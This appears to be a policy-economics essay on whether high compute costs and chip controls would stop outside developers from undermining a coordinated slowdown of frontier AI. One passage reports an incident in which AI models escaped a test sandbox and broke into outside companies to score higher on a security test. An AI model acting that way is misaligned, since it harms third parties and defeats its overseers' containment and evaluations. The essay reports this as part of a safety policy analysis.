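# Compute and capital costs as barriers to entry when AI developers restrain themselves

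## Restraint, outsiders and barriers to entry

In economics, a barrier to entry is anything that keeps newcomers out of a market they could otherwise profit from. Economists developed the idea to explain why firms in some industries earn high profits for decades without attracting rivals. Barriers to entry also matter when producers agree to limit output, because outsiders can sell what the group withholds. Many agreements among producers of metals, oil and crops have failed this way.

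In 2026 the same problem arose for artificial intelligence. Leaders of several companies that build the most capable models called for slower development, but developers outside any such agreement could carry on. One argument is that restraint in AI would be better protected from outsiders than a commodity agreement. Training a frontier model, one that matches the highest capability anyone has reached, is very expensive, and few organizations control advanced chips, so outsiders should be few and slow.

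### The calls of 2026

Restraint can mean a full pause or only a deliberate slowdown in developing more capable AI. Developers can agree on it among themselves, or a government can impose it. Its advocates want more time for safety work. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, one of a series of essays on building advanced AI safely, argues that this work takes a while, and that developers who run out of time for it before building the next generation of systems will fail, with humanity as the casualty. Having AI systems do the safety work helps, but they need time too.

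On June 4, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown or pause. *When AI builds itself*, by co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, described how much of its AI development Anthropic had already handed to its own models. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Clark and Favaro thought that if the trend continued, an AI system might one day design its own successor without human help, which the field calls recursive self-improvement, and people might lose control of the result.

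*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes two of the demanding requirements that Clark and Favaro set for a pause. Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Clark and Favaro compared this with nuclear arms control but expected it to be harder because, as quoted in To Vima, "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos." They added that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead."

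Others in the field disagreed about who should set the rules and whether the worry behind the essay was justified. The Philadelphia Inquirer article *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* also described a report OpenAI had published a day earlier, in which the company said it wanted democratic governments to set the rules and no single lab to set the pace. In *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), researchers at the Internet Governance Project rejected the essay's underlying worry, disputing that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system.

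On July 21 OpenAI disclosed an accident in which its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models did this to score higher on a security test. A week later employees of the leading American AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. The office of Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman who backed the statement, put the count above 1,300 by August 4. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, which they said the world lacks. They did not yet ask any company to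 slow down.

One reason to ask a government is that no company can credibly slow down by itself, according to the experts Nolan spoke to, because less cautious rivals would pull ahead. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each has reason to defect. Every lab might be safer if all slowed together, but any lab that slows alone risks losing to its rivals.

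On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He said this did not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to safeguard each model and to align it, that is, to make its behavior match what its developers intend, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed first placing evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, a step Anthropic adopted at once, then setting common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that by that evening Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the direction of his proposal.

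Advocates of a slowdown disagree about how much time would be enough, and therefore about how high any barrier to entry must be. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In a second essay at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he again called for a slowdown but described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland (2026) replied a day later for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks getting the risk very low takes many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and that an international deal is therefore probably necessary.

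### Participants and the outside fringe

A restraint's participants are the developers it binds. The outside fringe is all the developers it does not bind, each of them small compared with the participants when the restraint begins. Economists use "fringe" in the same sense for the small producers outside a cartel.

Who belongs to the fringe depends on who joins the agreement. If Anthropic slowed alone, OpenAI and Google would be outside it, but they are rivals of Anthropic's size rather than a fringe, and the restraint would collapse for the reason the July signers gave. If all the leading American companies slowed together, the outsiders would be Chinese developers, smaller firms elsewhere and the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If China's government also joined, only smaller companies and other states would be left in the fringe. Negotiators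 therefore partly determine the fringe when they choose whom to invite. The definition also assumes that the fringe is small. A Chinese developer with state money may not be, and Berkowitz noted in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

An agreement to hold back can also fail because a participant cheats. Clark and Favaro asked for verification to prevent this, so that, as the Inquirer reported, nobody could use a coordinated slowdown to jump ahead in secret. Inspectors and embedded evaluators address cheating, but they do nothing about a developer that never signed the agreement. High entry costs are supposed to keep that developer out, and either protection can fail while the other works.

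Some advocates of restraint will find the comparison with a cartel unfair, since a cartel withholds output to raise its price and they want to withhold capability to gain time. Their critics see less of a difference. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quoted the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who read Amodei's essay as a case for stopping open source and concentrating power with Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was a bid for regulatory capture. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination among companies are legally challenging and need government support. Whatever the motive, barriers that keep outsiders from reaching the withheld capability also protect the participants' profits from competition.

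### A cartel with a fringe

In the standard model, a large group of producers, the cartel, sets the price. Many small producers, the fringe, take that price as given and produce as much as is profitable. The cartel supplies the rest of the demand. When it raises the price, it loses sales because buyers purchase less and the fringe produces more.

Economists express these responses as elasticities. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 10% change in price moves the quantity by 5%. Write e_D for the size of the elasticity of total demand, e_F for the elasticity of fringe supply and s for the cartel's share of the market. The elasticity of the demand facing the cartel is then

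(e_D + (1 − s)·e_F) / s

When the price rises by 1%, total market sales fall by e_D percent, and the fringe, which holds a share of 1 − s, increases its own sales by e_F percent. The cartel therefore loses sales equal to e_D + (1 − s)e_F percent of the market. Dividing by s gives the loss as a percentage of the cartel's own sales.

In a market of 100 units with a demand elasticity e_D = 0.5 and a fringe supply elasticity e_F = 1, a cartel that sells 50 units loses 20% of its sales when the price rises 10%. Buyers then want 95 units and the fringe raises its supply from 50 to 55, which leaves the cartel with 40. If the cartel instead starts with 90 units and the fringe with 10, buyers again want 95, but the fringe supplies only 11, so the cartel keeps 84 and loses about 7%.

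| Cartel's share | Elasticity facing the cartel | Sales lost after a 10% price rise | Change in cartel's revenue | Part of the cartel's cut that the fringe replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 20% | −12% | one half |
| 75% | 1.0 | 10% | −1% | one third |
| 90% | 0.67 | 7% | +2.7% | one sixth |
| 100% | 0.5 | 5% | +4.5% | none |

At these elasticities, a cartel with less than three quarters of the market loses revenue by raising its price, though it may still gain if the output it cuts was expensive to produce. The last column matters most for the comparison with AI. When the cartel has half the market, the fringe replaces 5 of the 10 units it withdraws, compared with 1 of 6 when the cartel has nine tenths.

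Entry barriers limit e_F, the elasticity of outsiders' supply. In the first months after a price rise, outsiders can do little beyond running their existing plant harder, but they can do far more once they have had time to build. If e_F is only 0.1, a cartel with half the market faces a demand elasticity of 1.1. If e_F rises to 3, the same cartel faces an elasticity of 4, and a 10% price rise reduces its sales by about 40%. With the same e_F of 3, a cartel with 90% of the market still faces an elasticity below 0.9. A large market share and outsiders' inability to expand therefore both protect a cartel, and weakness in one matters less when the other is strong.

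AI fits this model badly in one respect. Participants in a restraint keep selling their existing models and hold back a more capable one that nobody has built yet, so no price rises for outsiders to respond to. The effect of the restraint depends on when an outsider reaches the withheld capability. If the participants would have reached it at full speed on date T0, and the first outsider reaches it on date T1, the restraint can delay its arrival by at most T1 − T0. Amodei made the same point in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, saying that American companies' lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, because unrestrained Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further.

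Because restraint in AI delays a capability rather than limiting a quantity, a small fringe of outsiders can matter more than it would in a commodity cartel. If an outside tin producer replaces a sixth of the missing tin, the other five sixths is still missing. But one outsider with a model at the withheld capability may undo most of the restraint's purpose, and nearly all of it if the outsider releases the model's weights, because copies cost almost nothing. It is therefore more useful to track the largest single outsider than the fringe's total share of the market, or even of the world's AI chips. Hundreds of companies that together hold a third of the chips may never reach the capability, while a single developer with a few percent in one place might.

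Outsiders normally trail the leaders by some interval, the catch-up lag, which is short partly because they can study and imitate the leaders' released models. When the leaders hold back, nobody has built the next model for outsiders to imitate, so T1 − T0 could be longer than the lag measured during a race. It could also be shorter, because money, researchers and customers may move to the developers that are still going forward, and the reward for taking the lead grows as the leaders wait.

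### Two definitions of a barrier

In *Barriers to New Competition* (1956), the economist Joe Bain argued that an industry has barriers to entry to the extent that established firms can, in the long run, charge more than the competitive price without attracting new firms. George Stigler, in *The Organization of Industry* (1968), defined a barrier as a cost of production that a newcomer has to bear and that established firms did not.

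The two definitions can disagree about whether a large capital requirement is a barrier. Suppose that a plant costs $1 billion and that each of three established firms has paid for one. A fourth firm considers building, sees that its own output would push the price down, doubts that it would recover its $1 billion, and stays out. The three go on charging more than the competitive price. Bain would call this a barrier, and he counted capital requirements among the causes of barriers. On Stigler's definition there may be none, since the established firms paid the same $1 billion that the fourth would. But if banks lend to the established firms at 8% and to the newcomer at 12%, the newcomer pays $120 million a year in interest on $1 billion while the others pay $80 million, and the extra $40 million is a barrier in Stigler's sense too.

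Both cases occur in frontier AI. The leading developers paid for their computing clusters, and to that extent a newcomer faces the same cost they did. American export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, are a barrier under either definition, because a Chinese developer has to do without those chips or get equivalent computing power at greater cost, while an American company can order them. A latecomer may also pay less than the pioneers did, because it can use methods they paid to discover. Stigler's approach suits this case better than Bain's, and his comparison then favors the entrant.

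A broad definition of a barrier to entry is useful for judging a restraint. Under this definition, a barrier is anything that keeps an outsider from producing what the participants withhold. This is closer to Bain's definition than to Stigler's, because it concerns whether entry happens rather than who paid which costs. But Stigler's definition helps show something that Bain's does not. If the only barrier is a large cost, somebody has already paid it, and an equally wealthy investor or a government can pay it again.

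Neither definition deals with delay, which matters for AI. Bain was concerned with the long run, so an obstacle that an entrant overcomes after two years is not a barrier in his sense. Yet two years is all Amodei said he needed. Lifland would want an obstacle that lasts several times as long.

### The argument

The argument that cost and chips protect AI restraint has five premises.

1. Restraint fails if outsiders soon reach the capability that the participants withhold.
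2. Reaching it takes an outlay that few can make.
3. Money alone does not buy the chips.
4. Neither better algorithms nor copying removes the need for them.
5. The few who can pay, states included, are themselves restrained or slow.

The conclusion is that the outside fringe in AI is smaller and slower than the fringes that broke commodity agreements.

Almost everyone in the debate accepts the first premise, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Sacks and others used it in September to argue against slowing down at all, while Lifland uses it to argue for a treaty. The word "soon" in the premise is too vague, because an outsider who arrives after eighteen months is late enough for some versions of Amodei's plan but far too early for Lifland's.

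Premises 2 and 3 exclude different people. A high price excludes the poor, but a shortage of chips or a government ban on their sale can exclude the rich as well. Premise 3 can therefore apply to a wealthy state even when premise 2 does not. Advocates of pacing seem to know this. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, followed Amodei's September essay by calling for a block on sales of the most advanced chips to adversarial nations like China, and his November essay again proposes both coordinating with China and maintaining export controls. If they thought the expense of training was enough protection, they would have less reason to insist on the controls.

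The fourth premise matters more than its wording suggests, because it concerns whether the second and third will stay true. Better algorithms and data raise the capability that a developer gets from a given amount of compute, the computing work that goes into training and running a model. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can further reduce the compute needed. During a race these gains do not obviously help outsiders overtake anyone, since the leaders use the same methods on more chips and move ahead again. Under a restraint the leaders cannot respond this way, so the withheld capability becomes a fixed or slowly moving target, and each gain in efficiency lowers the number of chips that an outsider needs to reach it. The cost of reaching the frontier can keep rising every year while the cost of reaching last year's frontier falls, and under a pause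 outsiders pay the lower cost. For the barrier to hold, outsiders must not only still need chips but need more than the largest of them can get, for as long as the restraint lasts.

The fifth premise depends most on politics. A state that can afford the outlay might be inside the agreement, outside it and short of chips, or behind in research. The first claim would fail if the state broke the treaty, the second if it smuggled in chips or made its own, and the third if its research program sped up. Axios reported in July that American labs and policymakers already feared that a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China, where open-weight models were closing the gap.

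Even if all five premises hold, they support only a comparison, which is not enough to show that a restraint would last. Outsiders in mining can take years to open a new mine, and some commodity agreements lasted for years before outside supply undermined them. There could be far fewer outsiders in AI, with only two or three developers, and they could still arrive within months.

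## What it costs to enter at the frontier

The second premise is that few can afford to reach the withheld capability. "The cost of a model" can mean any of four sums, which can differ by a factor of a hundred. The first is the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. The second is the cost of development compute, which covers that run and all the computing that leads up to it, such as experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. The third is the cost of building the data center that both require. The fourth is the company's yearly bill for chips, power and staff, part of which goes to serving customers. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending under $6 million on a 2024 model, it was counting only the final run.

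### The final training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) wrote the standard history of these costs, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They studied 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most compute at the time. They estimated the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, then counted only the value this hardware lost during each training run. They assumed it lost about 28% of its value a year, because newer chips do the same work for less money. They also added the cost of electricity.

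On this measure, the cost of a frontier run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, was the most expensive at $40 million. When Cottier and colleagues used cloud rental prices instead, costs were about twice as high, but the growth rate hardly changed. They projected that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, which only the best-funded organizations could pay. They also thought that a small number of frontier developers might find it easier to coordinate on responsible development, which is close to the argument that high costs protect developers' restraint from new entrants.

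Researchers and engineers are expensive too. Cottier and colleagues added up the cost of staff and of all the computing used to develop GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total, staff 29% to 49% and energy only 2% to 6%. The staff figures are rough, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of their time the 284 people credited on GPT-4 spent on it. Still, an outsider who gets chips cheaply would probably face large costs.

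The largest training runs that outsiders can estimate have so far cost less than the forecast implied. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record for the most expensive run in the database of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. As of July 2026, the record run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, whereas growth of 2.4 times a year would have made it about 18 times as much. The true record may be higher, because the database can only include runs whose size somebody can estimate. But companies also have reasons to keep the final run small. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, probably because OpenAI was under market pressure and a larger run would have taken longer.

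For a single run, anyone can make an estimate with a formula that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used in work for Epoch AI:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A chip's peak speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second under ideal conditions, and its utilization is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. Multiplying peak speed by utilization and by 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour, gives the FLOP one chip does in an hour. Dividing the total FLOP in the run by that number gives the chip-hours it needs.

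The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Denain and Wu assumed a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is that of Nvidia's H100 chip and of the H800, a variant with slower connections. At 25% utilization, one chip does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, so the run needs about 560 million chip-hours. At $2.25 an hour, that costs $1.26 billion. Denain and Wu used a utilization of 15% to 35% for ordinary training and prices of $1.50 to $3.00, which gives these costs for a run of Grok 4's size:

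| Utilization | Chip-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2.25 an hour | At $3.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 936 million | $1.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 25% | 562 million | $0.8 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 35% | 401 million | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.2 billion |

The table's middle estimate is well above the hundreds of millions in Poleg's chart, mostly because it uses rental prices, while the chart counts only lost hardware value and electricity. Denain and Wu also chose a low utilization to suit the H800, and better-connected chips would need fewer hours. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards, raises the cost because it keeps chips less busy. If half the run were reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, the middle estimate would rise from $1.3 billion to about $2.2 billion. Denain and Wu are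 unsure about that utilization, giving a range of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix.

A newcomer who already knew exactly what to train could rent enough compute to match the largest known training run for perhaps $1 billion to $3 billion. Few startups can raise that much, but many governments and large companies can.

### Development compute

Developers don't know in advance exactly what to train, and finding out costs more than the final training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only around $500 million of it went to the final runs of released models. To see whether this was also true of other developers, Denain and Wu looked at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that published their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They used the formula to estimate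 the cost of each company's final runs. They compared each company's spending with the models it released a quarter later, since a company pays for a model months before releasing it.

| Developer | Period | Development compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
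| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The shares are approximate. MiniMax's depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Z.ai reported what it paid for outside computing services but not what its own servers cost, so its actual development spending was higher. All three shares measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing than of the spending.

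Denain and Wu also tested whether developers behind the frontier spend a larger share on final runs, since they can learn from the leaders which methods work and skip much of the experimentation. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and with only three companies, Denain and Wu called the evidence inconclusive. If the prediction is right, the cost of matching an existing model is closer to the cost of its final run than to its development budget.

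Under a restraint, that discount shrinks because outsiders have no released model to imitate. Development compute is then a better guide to the cost of entry, unless the participants' unpublished results leak. One new capability would probably cost less than the $5 billion, which also paid for basic research and work on other products. But OpenAI's development spending was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, put Anthropic's at about $4.1 billion that year. MiniMax's entire budget of $141 million would have covered about ten days of OpenAI's development compute in 2024.

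### The data center

The data center full of chips needed for each training run costs many times more than the run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the cost they assigned to the run. They think the purchase price indicates how much capital a newcomer must raise and risk, while the smaller figure is more useful for studying the economics of training over many years.

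By 2026 the sums had grown about fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. To put both on a yearly basis, Epoch AI spreads the cost of the building and servers over their useful lives and adds the return that investors expect. Each $1 billion of servers and networking then costs about $240 million a year, and each $1 billion of buildings about $130 million. The total is about $8.5 billion a year, rising to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falling to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The model assumes American prices, grid power and one type of Nvidia server, so costs elsewhere could be quite different.

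The largest known site, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost about $35 billion. It has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. At the 25% utilization used above, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 33 days.

An outsider that only wanted to match that run would need far less. With 100,000 H100-class chips, the run would take nearly eight months. A cluster that size is a seventh of New Carlisle and would cost about $5 billion if costs scale in proportion, and the outsider would still own the chips afterward. The leaders build bigger sites because they also run experiments, serve customers and train larger models every year. A developer trying to match a capability that is no longer advancing can spend less by training more slowly, which a competitor in a race cannot do.

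Building also takes time, even for those with the money. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If developers restrained themselves for the extra year or two that Amodei asked for, an outsider who began building on the first day would have its chips running only near the end and would still have to train its model. The delay is only a small obstacle to an outsider whose site is already under construction, and who could use a pause to catch up.

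### A leading company's yearly bill

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. If sums like these are taken as the price of entry, the frontier looks closed to almost everyone.

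But much of this computing serves paying customers. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, of which about $2.7 billion went to running models for users. That share has probably grown, since revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier. An outsider who only wants to reach a capability can do without most of the computing that serves customers.

Customers also pay for much of the leaders' development, and a newcomer has no customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Anthropic had therefore used only about $10 billion of outside money, net, to reach the frontier. A newcomer could not count on doing the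 same, because Anthropic's models were among the best available when it was selling them. Developers that restrained themselves would keep earning from their existing models, while an outsider selling a weaker model would have to get most of its funding from investors or a government.

### The argument that newcomers are already shut out

From 2025 onward, some investors and commentators concluded that no newcomer could reach the frontier. A gigawatt site costs tens of billions of dollars and takes a year or more to build, and only about five companies had computing on that scale and were trying to build general AI. A newcomer might find a better training method, but methods spread quickly. By the time it had raised the money and built a data center, the leaders would have copied the method and used it on far more chips. Investors who foresee this will not fund the newcomer.

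In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. Such a model costs a lot to develop and little to serve to each additional customer, so the largest seller has the lowest development cost per customer. But the two economists expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

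Both arguments describe a race, and they weaken once the leaders have agreed not to respond to a better method by scaling it up. A newcomer can spend two years building its data center while the frontier moves little, so investors have less reason to stay away. In a long pause, models just behind the frontier would also be close to the withheld capability, and Vipra and Korinek expected many competitors at that level.

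The argument is stronger on who can enter at the frontier. The claim that only five companies have frontier computing is about chips as much as money, and a developer with neither cannot compete at the frontier whether or not the leaders pause.

### Renting

A company that builds a data center and then fails loses whatever it cannot recover by selling the site. Economists call such losses sunk costs, and they deter entry more than costs that stop when the firm gives up. Renting chips turns most of the capital cost into a running cost. A newcomer that rents 100,000 chips at $2.25 an hour each pays about $160 million a month. If it stops after three months of bad results, it has lost under $500 million instead of most of $5 billion.

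Even leading developers commonly rent compute. MiniMax rents all its research compute, and Z.ai relies mainly on outside suppliers. Anthropic reached the frontier largely on chips that belonged to Amazon and Google. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement, disclosed in SpaceX's prospectus, under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data center clusters until May 2029. Each monthly payment to SpaceX, a competitor, is about the middle estimate of what it would cost to rent the compute for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

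Short contracts cost more, however. Anthropic said in its November filing that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, and it attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to this. A buyer gets the lower price by committing to pay for years, which makes the cost sunk again. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its cloud bills stay due. The company had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, it is also moving toward running its own data centers and expects to replace its short-term contracts with this cheaper capacity.

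Renting enough compute for one training run is expensive but feasible. It spares a newcomer the wait for a data center to be built and the risk of being left with a worthless one. Renting could also become cheaper under a restraint that covered training but not rentals. The rental market is tight in 2026 because the leading developers are racing. If participants in a restraint trained less, they would need fewer chips, and owners with idle capacity would look for other tenants.

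Most of the largest owners of rentable chips are American companies that would either take part in a restraint or answer to a government that backed one, so they could refuse to rent to an outsider no matter how much it offered.

### Borrowing

Lenders have also made it easier for companies to own data centers they cannot pay for themselves. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. By August 2026, outside investors had committed nearly that much in loans. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines this plan and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

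The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Investors lend to a company created for this purpose, which buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans, and if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the equipment sold. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these systems, has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt. Five developers borrowed another $15.2 billion to construct the buildings, and Google provides similar support for the rent.

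The interest rates show how much a backer is worth. Lenders accepted 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom supports but asked 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. On $30 billion, the difference of 2.75 percentage points would come to $825 million a year. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the value of the support, because the supported lenders also get their money back first. Even so, a developer without a backer would pay more to finance the same equipment, so the lack of a backer is a barrier to entry in Stigler's sense as well as Bain's.

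Epoch AI's finding concerns Anthropic, which already had billions in revenue and one of the best models in the world. Its lenders could expect customers to pay for the chips, and by May 2026 its revenue had passed an annual rate of $47 billion. A newcomer with no customers can offer lenders only the resale value of its equipment and a promise to repay. The evidence does not show that investors would lend a newcomer $35 billion. Only a small part of Anthropic's loan lacked outside support, which suggests they would want someone else to carry most of the risk.

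But an outsider does not need to borrow on Anthropic's scale to match a fixed target. A supplier eager for sales could offer the kind of support Broadcom gave Anthropic for a $5 billion chip purchase, and a rich parent company or a government could guarantee the whole loan. Premise 2 therefore holds well for startups and universities, but for large companies and wealthy states it holds only while the target keeps moving or they cannot get the chips.

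## Who holds the advanced chips

The third premise is that money alone is not enough to get the chips. An outsider with $5 billion for a cluster may still fail to get one. Other buyers may have taken the supply, which a high enough bid would overcome, or owners and sellers may refuse to deal with the outsider at any price.

### The supply chain

Only a few firms can design advanced AI chips, manufacture them, build the lithography machines that print their circuits, or make the high-bandwidth memory they use.

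Design is the most open of these steps, though Nvidia dominates it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million of its H100 chips. Google designs its own chips, and its supplier Broadcom shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 to match the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips in large numbers, and smaller Chinese firms such as Cambricon and Alibaba are expanding. A rich newcomer can hire engineers to design a chip, as Google and Amazon did, but it then needs a factory to make it.

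TSMC of Taiwan makes the best chips. Its process for Nvidia's newest generation fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimeter. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million with its best process in mass production. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage in density through 2030.

SMIC is behind mainly because it lacks lithography machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, has built these machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC instead prints the finest layers in several passes on older equipment, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI thinks Chinese-made versions probably won't arrive until after 2030.

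High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes about 52% of the world's supply in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to mass-produce it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, but only 11 times as much in 2028, so a rival can catch up sooner in memory than in lithography.

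Forecasts of when China will have its own advanced chip supply chain differ by up to a decade. *Escape Velocity*, by the industry analyst firm Futurum, forecasts Chinese memory of the newest class in 2028 and compute chips in 2027 or 2028. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written in 2025, predicted that China would make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if America strictly enforced its export controls. The later dates seem more likely because Futurum also considers compute chips the hard step without ASML's best machines. Those dates would leave enough time for Amodei's extra year or two and possibly for Lifland's much longer slowdown. But an outsider does not need a rival supply chain if it can buy, rent or smuggle chips from the existing one.

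### Owners and users

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the five, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

To get these shares, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips the main designers have sold, mostly from their revenue. It then divides the chips among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and runs simulations to put ranges on the results. It cannot identify the individual owners of a significant minority of the chips. Designers also book revenue weeks or months before the chips start running, and theoretical peak speed overstates the performance of chips with poor software. The count leaves out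 chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is the most important gap for judging a restraint.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also counts chips by location and reports that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This count is possible because Taiwan packages almost all advanced AI chips and customs records show where they go next.

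The leading developers use much less compute than these owners hold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's running AI chips at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably account for less than half. The rest goes to recommendation systems for advertising and social media, smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI. Cloud companies that rent to any customer hold much of it. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

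Epoch AI's figures imply that between 12 million and 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. A 100,000-chip cluster, which could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in eight months, is less than 1% of that total. Rental supply is tight, and prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, but an outsider with enough money could outbid others for that many chips. If it cannot get them, the owners or their governments have probably refused it access.

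### Cost and control

Money can overcome a cost barrier, but a control barrier exists because someone has decided not to sell. Whoever made that decision can reverse it, so the barrier can disappear within weeks, whereas building a factory or a data center takes years.

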